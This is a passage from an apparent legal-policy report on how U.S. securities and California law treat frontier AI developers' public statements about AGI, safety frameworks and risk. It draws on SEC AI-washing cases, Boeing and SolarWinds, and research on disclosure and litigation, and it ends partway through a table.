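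An opinion is harder to classify, because it describes the speaker's mind and may also imply something about the world. The leading case is *Omnicare* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, stated in a registration statement that it believed its contracts with drug companies were lawful. The federal government later sued it over alleged kickbacks, and investors sued under Section 11. Cleary Gottlieb's *In Omnicare, Supreme Court Clarifies the Scope of Liability* (2015) sets out the ways such a statement can create liability. Take a developer that says "we believe this model is safe to release":

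- **The belief is insincere.** The executive who said it privately thinks the model is dangerous.
- **The opinion contains a false fact.** The executive adds "because it passed our biological weapons tests," and it failed one.
- **The opinion omits facts about its basis.** The company never ran those tests, or released the model against the advice of its own safety team.

The last of these matters most for AI safety because an investor can use it against an executive who was sincere. The U.S. Supreme Court (2015) reasoned that an opinion may "fairly imply facts about the inquiry the issuer conducted" or about what the issuer knew. But the Court also held that an opinion isn't misleading merely because the company knew of a fact that weighed against it. Justice Elena Kagan gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful and doesn't mention that one junior attorney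 had doubts, when six senior colleagues had approved the conduct.

A developer can therefore call a model safe without listing every researcher who disagreed. Its position would be weaker if one of those researchers ran the team responsible for judging the model's safety. Appeals courts in New York and California have applied the same approach to Rule 10b-5.

Forecasts get more protection under the safe harbor, which now covers Anthropic's forecasts but won't cover OpenAI's while that company is private. It includes spoken forecasts if the speaker directs listeners to written warnings. A one-line post usually carries no warnings, so a listed company's executive who posts a forecast that way would have to rely on the investor being unable to prove that the executive knew it was false.

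Many forecasts also imply something about the present. Tesla had said it was "on track" to build 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of 2017. In *Wochos v. Tesla* (2021), the Ninth Circuit held that these statements were still forward-looking, because any production goal implies that the company thinks it can be met. A false statement about how many cars the line was already building would not have been protected as forward-looking. By the same logic, "we are on track for AGI" is probably a forecast, while "our latest model already does most of our research" is a statement of fact.

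Statements of present or past fact have the simplest rule. The speaker is exposed if the statement was untrue or a half-truth.

### Four sentences about AGI and safety

The sentences below are illustrations, not quotations from any company.

| Illustration | Kind of statement | What would have to be true | Omission that could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We expect AGI by 2028" | Forecast and opinion | The company expects it and has the kind of basis investors would assume | Its own budget assumes 2032, or the date depends on data centers that it cannot pay for |
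| "We have built AGI" | Present fact, if the context gives "AGI" a clear meaning | A system that fits that meaning exists now | The system fails at much of the work that the definition covers |
| "Safety is our priority" | Puffery | Almost nothing that a court could test | Usually none, unless the company adds detail |
| "We will not release a model above this threshold without these safeguards" | Forecast of the company's own conduct, with a claim about its present intention | The company means to keep the promise and has some way to tell when a model crosses the threshold | It has already planned an exception, or its tests cannot settle the question |

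Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale whose lowest level, "emerging AGI," already included ChatGPT. A company could therefore have announced AGI in 2023 under DeepMind's scale while it was still debatable whether its system met OpenAI's definition.

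An investor who sues over the bare claim "we have built AGI" would have trouble proving it false. A court might treat the claim as an opinion about how to use a disputed word, or even as puffery. The company loses much of that protection if it defines the term, because investors can then compare the product with the definition. A company would also be unwise to rely on a private definition. OpenAI, for example, could hardly announce AGI without explanation and later claim to have meant something far weaker than the definition in its charter.

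Suppose a developer defines AGI as a system that can do 90% of office tasks as well as a trained employee. It announces that its new model did 460 of 500 such tasks, or 92%. If it started with 800 tasks and dropped 300 that the model had failed, the full result was:

460 ÷ 800 = 57.5%

The 92% figure is correct for the 500 tasks, but omitting the other 300 makes it a half-truth. The investor would sue over the test result, which can be checked, and the word "AGI" matters little here. The SEC has brought similar cases over exaggerated product claims.

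If an executive says "we expect AGI by 2028," the best evidence of whether the executive believed it would come from the company's own planning. An executive who gives that date in interviews while approving a budget based on AGI arriving in 2032 might have an explanation, such as a policy of budgeting cautiously. Without one, the budget suggests that the executive didn't believe the forecast. A forecast that turns out wrong proves very little, because experts disagree widely on the date.

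A company takes on more legal risk when it adds specifics to a statement like "Safety is our priority." If it adds that it spends a fifth of its computing power on safety research, it has made a factual claim that can be checked against its usage logs. A specific statement can also mislead investors through what it omits. "Safety is our priority, which is why outside experts test every model" would do so if the company left out that the experts asked for six weeks with the last model and got two days.

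### Boeing's assurances after a crash

A general assurance can also carry legal weight because of its context. In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed in Indonesia. The SEC (2022) found that after the crash, an internal Boeing review had identified an ongoing "airplane safety issue" in MCAS, a flight control function, and that Boeing had begun to redesign it. A month after the crash, Boeing assured the public in a press release that the plane was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies." Its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, had edited and approved the release. Boeing did not mention the review or the redesign, and it selected facts from an Indonesian government report that pointed to pilot error and poor maintenance.

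A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346, and regulators grounded the fleet. About six weeks later, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told analysts and reporters that no "surprise or gap" had slipped through the plane's certification. The SEC found that he knew of information that called parts of that process into question. Boeing agreed to pay $200 million and Muilenburg $1 million, without admitting or denying the findings.

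The sentence about the skies would look like puffery in an advertisement, but Boeing published it after a crash, in response to the question investors were asking, and had an internal finding that suggested otherwise. The SEC charged only negligence, which is enough under parts of Section 17(a) of the 1933 Act that only the government can enforce. A private investor suing under Rule 10b-5 would have had to prove scienter on the same facts. Because both defendants settled, no court in the SEC's case decided whether the press release was misleading.

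An AI developer could make the same mistake by saying "Our models are as safe as any on the market" after one of its models damages a customer's systems. The statement might ordinarily be harmless, but it would be legally risky if the developer's engineers had just traced the damage to a flaw they were still fixing.

### SolarWinds' website

SolarWinds sold software for managing computer networks. During 2020, hackers widely believed to be Russian intelligence officers hid malicious code in its updates. The SEC sued the company and its security chief, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. It relied partly on a "Security Statement" that the company had posted on its website before the attack. The statement described practices such as strong passwords and limits on which staff could access which systems.

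SolarWinds argued that it had written the page for customers. Morrison Foerster's *The SEC Backs Down in Landmark Cybersecurity Enforcement Case Against SolarWinds* notes that the page went up nearly a year before the IPO, when the company had no public investors. Judge Paul Engelmayer rejected the argument in July 2024 because anyone, including investors, could read the page, which made it part of the "total mix of information."

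The judge let the SEC proceed on the claims about passwords and access and dismissed the rest of the case. The SEC had cited emails, presentations and audits in which staff described serious failures in both areas. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that, if those allegations were accurate, the page was misleading "by a wide margin."

By April 2025, after the two sides had exchanged evidence, the SEC acknowledged in a joint statement of facts that SolarWinds had implemented practices described on the page, including assigning access by role and enforcing password complexity, according to *SolarWinds Dismissed* (Tannenbaum, Rudawski and colleagues, 2025). The parties announced a settlement in principle in July. Instead of completing it, the SEC dropped the case on November 20, 2025, and it cannot bring the same claims again. Its notice, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (SEC, 2025), describes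 the decision as an exercise of the agency's discretion that "does not necessarily reflect the Commission's position on any other case."

The dismissal leaves the 2024 ruling as one trial judge's opinion, which is persuasive but not binding on other courts, and he had to assume that the SEC's allegations were accurate. His reasoning about websites is still sound, and it applies easily to a system card. Tannenbaum and colleagues read the dismissal as part of the SEC's shift toward pursuing more blatant misstatements that harm investors, but that shift doesn't restrain private plaintiffs. SolarWinds had already paid $26 million to settle a shareholder suit.

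A company can have a real practice that its staff sometimes fail to follow, and an angry internal email about one failure doesn't show that the practice didn't exist. Whether such a failure makes the company's public statement false depends on the exact wording. One missed test would contradict "we test every model", but not necessarily "we test models for dangerous abilities before release".

### When a developer weakens its safety framework

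A safety framework contains every kind of statement. It usually opens with praise of the company's values, then describes present safeguards, gives opinions about risk and makes promises about future models. Anthropic made the most disputed promise about future models.

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models advanced faster than its safety procedures.

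Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote of the latter that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It described the goals in a new safety roadmap as "not hard commitments." It kept a commitment to delay dangerous models in two situations:

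- Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk.

In the first case, Anthropic would delay until it could make a strong argument that the risk was contained, or until it no longer had a significant lead. In the second, it would delay until it matched its competitors' protections. Neither case covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless, which is when a pause would hurt Anthropic most.

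Anthropic (2026) said it made the change because its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, federal politics had turned toward competitiveness, and one company might be unable to build the strongest protections alone. In comments to *Time*, quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive asked what sense unilateral commitments made "if competitors are blazing ahead." Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments.

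Breaking a promise is securities fraud only if the promise was deceptive when the company made it. In *Wharf v. United International Holdings* (2001), the Supreme Court held a company liable for selling an option that it secretly intended not to honor. Anthropic has good evidence that it intended to follow its policy. In May 2025 it activated the stricter protections that the policy required for more dangerous models, and it announced the 2026 change to the policy on the day the change took effect.

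An investor would have a better claim over what Anthropic left out when it described the commitment. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving personal views on the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy. The policy also specifically warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. The post concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself. Someone who only heard an executive say "we will pause" in an interview would not have seen the warning, so the short version was the riskier statement. A developer can reduce the risk by adding "under our current policy, which we may change."

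A developer could also face a claim over the timing of a policy change. Suppose its managers decide on February 1 to drop a commitment, but leave it on the website until February 24 and sell shares to investors in between. Those investors would have bought while the company was still publishing a promise it had already decided not to keep.

Even then, an investor who cares only about profit might struggle to show a loss. If the old commitment carried a 10% chance of a pause that would cost shareholders $40 billion, dropping it was worth something to them:

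10% × $40 billion = $4 billion

The share price might rise on the news. Investors would be far more likely to sue after an accident that the abandoned safeguard could have prevented, when they could claim that the company had misled them about the danger.

A developer that doesn't follow its published framework is in a worse position than one that openly weakens it, because the framework then falsely describes what the developer is doing. In version 3.0 of its framework, Anthropic wrote that it would maintain or improve its existing protections against biological and chemical weapons, including filters at least as robust as its first ones. If a listed developer switched off its filters for a large customer while publishing that statement, the case would closely resemble the one the SEC originally alleged against SolarWinds. If an executive who knew about this then assured analysts that the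 company was following its framework, the case would also resemble Boeing's.

Anthropic's own oversight rules would produce much of the evidence. The policy provides for anonymous staff reports of noncompliance, quarterly updates to the board on those reports, and an outside review of procedures about once a year. Plaintiffs could use these records against the company, as the SEC did with SolarWinds' audits. But they would help the company if they showed that it had looked for problems and corrected its public statements when it found them.

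Investors also need to know which version of the policy was in force when they bought. Anthropic lists three further versions between April 2 and May 26, 2026.

### California's ban on false statements

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million also may not make such a statement about whether it is following its published framework. Both bans apply whether or not anyone bought a share. They could also cover a developer that exaggerates a danger, since the law does not distinguish between overstating and understating risk.

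Neither ban applies to a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. An executive who sincerely tells reporters that a model can't help anyone make a weapon, without checking whether the company has tested it, may be acting in good faith but probably not reasonably. The executive could still escape liability under Rule 10b-5, which requires scienter and not just carelessness. An honest estimate of the chance of disaster, such as Amodei's 10% to 25%, would probably qualify for the exception if the speaker could explain how they reached it.

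SB 53 also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish under it. If a developer materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Breaking a promise in the required framework therefore has a legal consequence that a broken promise usually lacks under securities law. Anthropic addresses SB 53 in a separate compliance framework, so departing from its Responsible Scaling Policy would not necessarily breach the duty to comply. However, a false public statement about following that policy could still be a false statement about managing catastrophic risk.

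The penalties are small. Only California's attorney general can sue, for at most $1 million per violation. Mowshowitz reported third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion for Anthropic, or about $1 million every eight minutes. Amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and added the good-faith exception, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A developer found to have lied about catastrophic risk would probably lose more from the damage to its reputation and the shareholder suits that would follow.

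Readers discussing *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* disagreed about whether the ban gives developers another reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. The largest developers can't avoid it entirely, because the law requires them to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, along with the results, when they release a new frontier model.

### The quiet period before an offering

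A company preparing to sell shares can break securities law even with accurate statements, which the rules on fraud don't cover. Section 5 of the 1933 Act bans offers to the public before the company has publicly filed its registration statement, and the SEC counts publicity that stirs up interest in the shares as an offer. After the public filing, the company may make oral offers, but written ones generally have to follow the rules for a prospectus. Lawyers call the time when these limits apply the quiet period, and a violation "gun-jumping." Buyers can demand their money back for a year after a violation.

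*Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders during the company's 2004 public offering. Google added the whole interview to its prospectus, which made the founders' remarks subject to Section 11, and warned investors that it might have to buy back shares.

SEC Rule 169 lets a company that isn't yet listed keep publishing factual business information of the kind it regularly gives to customers and others who aren't acting as investors. A system card fits that description fairly well if the company has always published one with each model. The rule doesn't cover forward-looking information, so an essay predicting AGI by 2028 falls outside it. Publishing the essay could still be legal, but the company would have to argue that it wasn't promoting the shares. Even a warning that AI could kill everyone could help promote them, because investors may take it as a sign of how powerful the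 product is.

OpenAI is still in the strictest stage, because a confidential draft doesn't count as a public filing. It may announce a planned offering with only basic details, as it did in June, and may privately sound out large institutional investors. Anthropic's lawyers have had less to worry about since its shares began trading. But dealers must generally provide a prospectus to buyers for 25 days after an IPO, and companies usually stay cautious until that period ends, which for Anthropic is on December 13.

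### Telling some investors before others

The SEC's Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure") limits a listed company's freedom to give some investors information before the public. If a senior official, or anyone who regularly speaks to investors for the company, intentionally gives material nonpublic information to analysts or shareholders likely to trade on it, the company must publish it at the same time. If the disclosure was accidental, the company must publish promptly, normally within 24 hours or by the start of the next day's trading, whichever is later. The rule has applied to Anthropic since it listed but doesn't yet apply to OpenAI.

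Suppose Amodei told fund managers at a dinner that the next Claude model would be six months late because it had failed a safety test. If the delay was material, Regulation FD would require Anthropic to disclose it publicly. The rule wouldn't apply if he told a government official, or an outside evaluator such as METR that had agreed to keep the news confidential. It also doesn't cover ordinary conversations with journalists, though a careful company would not use one to release news that could move its share price.

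An executive's social media post can count as public disclosure, but only if investors know to look there. In 2012 Netflix's chief executive, Reed Hastings, wrote on his personal Facebook page that customers had watched more than a billion hours of video in a month. The SEC investigated and brought no case. In 2013 it advised companies that they could use social media for such news if they had told investors which accounts to follow. A developer whose chief executive announces test results on social media should therefore name the account in its filings.

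Only the SEC can enforce Regulation FD, and the penalties are modest for a large company. AT&T paid $6.25 million in 2022, a record at the time, after the SEC accused its staff of privately steering analysts toward lower revenue estimates. Regulation FD usually does not apply to a researcher who mentions a failed safety test to a friend at a hedge fund, because the researcher is too junior. If the friend trades on the information, both may be liable under insider trading law, which is much harsher.

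## The SEC's cases on exaggerated AI claims and the private suits beside them

Since 2024 the SEC has brought cases over AI washing, which means misleading investors by exaggerating what a company's AI does or how much the company uses AI. The defendants are mostly small companies and their founders, and none trains frontier models. The cases still matter to Anthropic and OpenAI because they are the best guide to which statements about AI the agency thinks it can prove false.

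### Claims, findings and penalties

The SEC's first cases on exaggerated AI claims were against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which paid a combined $400,000 without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2024). The table covers those two cases and the main ones since.

| Defendant | Claim | What the SEC found or alleges | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia (2024) | Its AI learned from clients' data to predict which companies would succeed | It did not have that AI | $225,000 penalty |
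| Global Predictions (2024) | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | The claim was false | $175,000 penalty |
| Former chief executive of Kubient, an advertising company (2024) | Its AI had prevented about 300% more advertising fraud than rival products | The software had analyzed no actual data | A year and a day in prison, in a parallel criminal case |
| Presto Automation (2025) | Its drive-through system eliminated human order taking | People processed the vast majority of orders | Cease-and-desist order, no fine |
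| Albert Saniger, founder of Nate (2025) | Its shopping app used AI to complete purchases without human involvement | Contractors placed orders by hand | Civil and criminal cases; he pleaded not guilty |
| Nathan Fuller, a crypto trader (2026) | AI trading bots would earn more than 100% in as little as 21 days | The bots were fake | SEC sued in May |
| GenesisAI and its founder (2026) | Figures for projected revenue, valuation and customer demand | The figures were misleading | Settled in August |

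Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test*, a law firm's survey of the earlier cases, traces the pattern back to Theranos. In 2021 the truck maker Nikola agreed to pay $125 million over claims about its technology, including a video of a prototype that seemed to be driving but was rolling downhill. In each case, the company claimed its product could do something it could not do, or could do only by means the company hid.

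The 2026 cases have less to do with AI itself. Bloomberg Law's *Texas Man Ran $12.3 Million AI-Based Crypto Scheme, SEC Says* (2026) reports that Fuller also falsely told investors that federal deposit insurance protected their money, a claim unrelated to AI. In the SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026), the alleged misstatements were about the business, not what its software could do. Investment Executive's *AI startup misled investors* adds that GenesisAI had raised more than $5.3 million through crowdfunding.

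### How Presto and Nate hid the people

Presto sold a system called Presto Voice to fast-food restaurants. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), the first version of Presto's own technology used software to turn the customer's speech into text, and workers in countries such as the Philippines and India read the text and entered the order. The software then read a confirmation back to the customer. That version needed a person for every order. A newer version, which Presto began testing in June 2023, still needed a person to enter about 70% of orders.

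Presto nevertheless told investors that its "non-intervention" rate was above 95%. It counted only interventions by restaurant staff, not those by overseas workers. If restaurant staff stepped in on 40 of 1,000 orders and overseas workers entered all 1,000, Presto's method would give 96%, even though no order was completed without human help.

Several executives had objected to how Presto described the system. In January 2023 one complained that the company was advertising accuracy above 95% to investors while "AI is doing NONE of the work." The SEC charged Presto under a provision that requires only negligence, and also charged it with lacking proper disclosure controls. Perera (2025) describes the settlement as non-monetary in *SEC Says Restaurant Tech Co. Misled Investors On AI Product*. Nasdaq had suspended trading in Presto's shares five months earlier.

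The allegations against Saniger are more serious because they involve deliberate concealment. The SEC (2025) alleges in its complaint that he told one investor Nate's app was more than 90% automated when contractors were placing virtually every order by hand. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, puts the true rate at "effectively zero percent." It alleges that Saniger restricted access to an internal dashboard showing the rate and told employees the figures were a trade secret.

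According to the SEC's *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025), Saniger raised over $42 million. The agency wants him to repay his gains with interest, pay a penalty and be banned from running a public company. He also faces two criminal counts, each carrying up to 20 years in prison. Quinn Emanuel calls this the first AI-disclosure case to head toward trial instead of settlement, so it may produce the first real ruling on how far the theory extends. The criminal court had scheduled a status conference for November 5, 2026.

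The SEC can prove claims like Presto's and Nate's false by comparing the number of orders that people entered with the number the company gave investors. It does not need an opinion on how intelligent the software was.

### The SEC looks at AI companies' disclosures

On October 30, 2026, four days after Anthropic's public filing, the SEC's enforcement director, David Woodcock, told Reuters that the agency was examining AI companies' disclosures. He said that if companies fail to disclose material information accurately, "then enforcement will be present" (Prentice (2026), *US SEC’s top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*).

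Concern about AI spending prompted the remarks. Shares in large technology companies had fallen that week after the companies disclosed how much cash they were spending on AI, and investors worried that circular deals had inflated a bubble. In a circular deal, a chipmaker might invest $10 billion in an AI developer, which then spends the $10 billion on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales, although no outside customer has paid for anything. PYMNTS's *SEC’s AI Disclosure Scrutiny Meets Growing Unease Over Infrastructure Financing* (2026) also links the remarks to infrastructure spending.

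In the reported remarks, Woodcock spoke of giving investors the full picture on potential risks, which could include safety, but he did not mention dangerous models. A developer whose suppliers are also its investors should probably expect questions about its revenue and computing contracts before any about safety.

The SEC is also bringing fewer cases. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) counts 348 enforcement actions in the fiscal year that ended in September, down from 456 the year before and 583 the year before that. The firm warns clients against assuming this lowers their risk, because Woodcock wants more cases on fraud and serious harm to investors, and the SEC is using AI to find them. Still, cases against public companies have become rare. O'Donoghue's *SEC enforcement actions fall to 16-year low in first half of 2026* reports only five in the first half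 of the fiscal year.

SEC staff can also challenge a company's claims without bringing a case. Donahue notes that during 2025 they used comments on filings to probe what companies said about AI. A company that receives such a comment only has to do some redrafting, and the comment usually arrives before investors have lost money.

### Counting the private suits

In a securities class action, one investor sues on behalf of everyone who traded the shares during a set period. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026) counts 121 new class actions in the first half of 2026, up 30% from 93 in the previous six months. Plaintiffs usually file more suits in the first half of a year, so that comparison exaggerates the trend a little. The increase from the first half of 2025, when they filed 114, was 6%.

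The growth in AI suits is clearer, with 15 filed in six months against 16 in all of 2025. But Cornerstone's category is much wider than AI washing. It covers companies that develop or use AI, make its hardware, run data centers or build autonomous vehicles, so a suit about the cost of a data center counts. Seven of the 15 suits related to AI development and five involved data centers. All 15 included claims under the statute that authorizes Rule 10b-5, and only one included a Section 11 claim.

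AI suits made up 13% of filings, excluding suits over mergers, but 73% of the losses. Cornerstone measures losses in two ways. One is the fall in a company's market value when the bad news comes out at the end of the period covered by the suit. AI suits accounted for $385 billion of the $529 billion total. The other measures the fall from the highest value during that period, which gives $1,349 billion of $1,858 billion. But two AI suits alone account for $1,235 billion of that second figure. Without them, the AI share would be:

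($1,349 billion − $1,235 billion) ÷ ($1,858 billion − $1,235 billion) ≈ 18%

Joseph Grundfest, a Stanford law professor and former SEC commissioner, makes a similar point about a few very large cases in Randall (2026), *AI lawsuits surge to dominate securities class action filings in 2026*.

Defendants will pay far less than these losses, which include share-price falls unrelated to fraud. Cooley's *Securities Class Action Trends* (2026) reports a median settlement of $20 million across all securities class actions in the first half of the year. In the settled cases that included fraud claims, the median settlement was 5.4% of a rough estimate of investors' losses.

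NERA, another consultancy, counted 118 new federal suits in the same period, according to Law360's *Midyear Trends, Takeaways as Securities Class Actions Surge* (2026). It also counted 56 dismissals, Cooley notes, a slower pace than the 136 in 2025. Cornerstone counted 39 settlements, so about three in five of the cases that ended in one of these two ways ended in dismissal:

56 ÷ (56 + 39) ≈ 59%

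This is only a rough guide, because the two firms count differently and the figures cover every kind of securities suit. A dismissal rate for the 2026 AI suits would mean little yet. The median dismissal comes a year and a half after the first complaint, so judges may not rule on many of them until late 2027.

### Two rulings and a settlement

Upstart, a lending platform, uses an AI model to predict whether borrowers will repay. Investors alleged that the model had performed badly when interest rates rose. In 2023 a federal judge in Ohio dismissed part of their suit, ruling that calling the model almost magical was puffery. The judge let them challenge the claim that the model had a significant advantage over traditional credit scores. Law360's *AI Governance Tips For Avoiding Securities Suits* describes a more recent class action in California that also concerns Upstart's statements about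 AI.

Corporate Compliance Insights cites the suit against Opendoor, an online platform for buying and selling homes, as another example of private AI-washing litigation. Investors claimed that Opendoor's pricing algorithm could not adjust to a changing housing market. The company agreed in 2025 to pay $39 million to settle.

Tesla shareholders had less success with a suit alleging that the company and Elon Musk had exaggerated how well its driver-assistance software worked and hidden the risk of accidents. In September 2024 a federal judge in San Francisco dismissed the complaint. She held that some of the statements were about future plans, that the shareholders had not shown others to be false when made, and that Musk's large share sales did not support a strong inference of fraud. The shareholders' case was weaker than the SEC's case against Presto because they had no internal count that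 contradicted a number Tesla had published.

### What carries over to a frontier developer

The cases on exaggerated capability apply most easily to frontier developers. A developer that claimed its agents finish 95% of tasks unaided, while its contractors quietly repaired half of them, would be doing what Presto did. Presto also called its speech recognition "our technology" for nearly a year when a supplier owned and operated it. A developer would have the same problem if it called a model its own without telling investors that it was built on a rival's freely available one.

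This kind of crude fakery is less likely at a large developer, because millions of customers use its released models and would notice if they did not work. Claims about what happens inside the company are harder for outsiders to check, and developers raise money partly on such claims. If a developer says that AI has doubled the speed of its research, or that an unreleased model can do a month's work in a day, investors depend on the company's own measurements, as Presto's investors did.

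A company can exaggerate its safety work in the same way when the claim is about something countable, such as how many models it tested for sabotage. None of the SEC's cases in the table concerns a safety claim. But the agency's order against Boeing, over the company's reassurances after a fatal crash, shows that the SEC will bring such a case when an internal finding contradicts a company's public statement.

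Private investors can struggle with such a case even when the statement was false. In a later suit against Boeing, investors alleged that the company had misled them about its commitment to safety before a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines plane in January 2024. Cornerstone reports that on July 20, 2026, the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed the order that had let them sue as a class. Their expert had listed possible ways to calculate damages but had not explained how to work out how much the alleged fraud inflated Boeing's share price on any given day.

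An AI developer's investors would face the same task. A developer might truthfully say in March that it tests every model for sabotage, then repeat this in June after skipping the tests on a new model. Suppose the skipped tests become public in November and the shares fall from $90 to $75. An investor who bought in April paid a fair price, but one who bought in July may have overpaid, though perhaps not by the full $15, since part of the fall could reflect fear of new regulation. The investors' expert would need a consistent method for separating the effect of the false statement from the effect of that fear. The Section 11 formula would spare the investors much of this work.

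It is harder to make a claim that a company understated a danger, because the complaint is usually that the company left something out. Investors have to identify a statement that the omission made misleading, as the Supreme Court required in *Macquarie*. The Presto case shows that the SEC can sometimes do this, since calling the technology "ours" was misleading only because Presto had not adequately disclosed the supplier's role.

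But Nate allegedly had a dashboard that showed its automation rate, while no developer has one for the chance of a catastrophe. The SEC or an investor would do better to ask about something the company measured, such as how often users got past its safeguards, than about the danger as a whole.

The SEC's current priorities also make such a case less likely. Mondaq's *SEC Enforcement in Financial Reporting and Disclosure* predicts that the agency will avoid aggressive theories about risk factors, such as those it pursued in its abandoned case against SolarWinds. It adds that the present leadership disfavors cases over unintentional errors and weak internal controls. Presto's settlement rested on negligence and weak controls, and the SEC issued the order six days before the change of administration in January 2025. The agency might not bring the same case today, but a case like Nate's, in which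 the founder was accused of lying about a number, still fits its priorities.

### Warnings of doom as marketing

Critics also accuse developers of exaggerating the danger of their products to make them sound powerful. An early example was GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in 2019. OpenAI withheld the full version because people might misuse it, and the decision drew worldwide press coverage. The company released the full version about nine months later, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

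A warning can be good marketing and still be sincere. OpenAI had described a concern about what people might do, and the fact that they mostly did not do it does not make the concern a lie. The evidence also suggests that Anthropic's executives did not exaggerate. Amodei gave his estimate of 10% to 25% in 2023, long before the company sold shares to the public, and Coxon accused executives of sounding calmer in the press than they do in private. A court would probably judge such an estimate under the *Omnicare* rules on opinions.

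Overstating danger could be fraud if the warning contains a false claim about what a model can do. A developer might announce that it is withholding a new model because the model can break into any bank, when its tests found only two minor flaws in one bank's website and the real reason for the delay is a shortage of chips. In *Virginia Bankshares v. Sandberg* (1991), the Supreme Court held that a company's directors can be liable for giving reasons they do not hold, if the statement also misleads people about the underlying facts. This announcement would misstate both the developer's reason and the model's abilities, which would make it ordinary AI washing.

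Who was harmed would depend on how the market reacted. If the announcement made the model sound valuable and the shares rose from $90 to $100, buyers at $100 would lose money when the truth came out. If it frightened shareholders into selling at $70 and the shares later recovered to $90, the sellers would have lost $20 a share. Sellers can sue under Rule 10b-5 but not under Section 11, and they would have a particularly strong case if the company had been buying back shares at $70.

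## Does fraud liability produce candor or silence?

Competent securities lawyers could disagree about how a frontier developer should respond to the risk of fraud liability. Some would advise it to disclose every alarming result, because investors can't easily sue over a danger that the company described to them, and others would advise it to publish as little as the SEC's forms allow. Since the early 1990s, accounting researchers have tested whether the threat of lawsuits increases or reduces disclosure, mostly by studying companies' forecasts of their own earnings, and their results conflict.

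### The argument for candor

A company can add a warning to its prospectus in a few lines, and leaving it out can lead to liability under Section 11 even if nobody meant to hide anything. Directors can't tell in advance which omission a plaintiff's lawyer will find, so the safe course is to disclose every risk.

Early bad news also limits the damages. Suppose a developer has told investors that its main model passed every safety test, and in March it learns that this was wrong. Correcting the statement would take $10 off the share price. Until the company does so, everyone who buys overpays by $10:

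Correction after one month: 20 million shares bought × $10 = $200 million

Correction after nine months: 180 million shares bought × $10 = $1.8 billion

Delaying disclosure may also make the share price fall further, because investors who learn that the company withheld a result for nine months will wonder what else it has withheld.

### The argument for silence

After an offering, most claims fall under Rule 10b-5, and *Macquarie* protects a company that says nothing at all about a subject. A specific statement gives plaintiffs something to check. If a developer writes that testers got past its safeguards in 3 of 40 attempts, a plaintiff can look for evidence that there were more. General praise of its commitment to safety is usually puffery, which is too vague to support a fraud claim, so the least informative statements are among the best protected.

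Written estimates can also become evidence of what managers knew, so a company may encourage its staff to share their opinions by phone instead. State of AI called existential risk an "unusually cheap thing" for Anthropic to discuss before it had to file disclosures. The subject also helped the company's brand.

The two arguments are strongest at different times. If both are right, a developer's first prospectus should be its most candid document, and its disclosures should become less detailed after the offering. A developer that keeps registering new shares to pay for data centers would stay exposed to Section 11, so the drop in detail should be smaller.

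### Whether warnings prevent lawsuits

Skinner (1994), in *Why Firms Voluntarily Disclose Bad News*, studied 93 NASDAQ companies from 1981 to 1990. They discussed earnings ahead of schedule only about once for every ten quarterly announcements. But they warned investors of large bad news 25% of the time, and announced large good news early only 6% of the time. Skinner attributed the difference to fear of lawsuits.

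Even so, three-quarters of the companies with bad news kept quiet, and later companies behaved much the same way. Starting from 107,307 quarterly announcements in the decade after October 2000, Billings and Cedergren (2015), in *Strategic Silence, Insider Selling and Litigation Risk*, found that 74% of companies about to disappoint investors gave no warning. Among those that had recently published forecasts, the figure was 52%. Managers who sold more shares in the two weeks after the current quarter's results were less likely to have warned about the next quarter. So some silence probably has more to do with managers' own trading than with legal advice.

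Whether warnings protect a company is harder to establish. In *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Disclosures*, Francis, Philbrick and Schipper (1994) found that companies that made more voluntary disclosures also faced more lawsuits. In *Earnings Disclosures and Stockholder Lawsuits*, Skinner (1997) found a similar pattern and explained that worse quarterly news makes both early disclosure and lawsuits more likely.

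A hypothetical group of 200 companies shows how this can mislead. In each row of the table, warning investors lowers the chance of a suit. In the total, the companies that warned were sued more often, because most of them had terrible news.

| | Warned | Of these, faced a suit | Stayed silent | Of these, faced a suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
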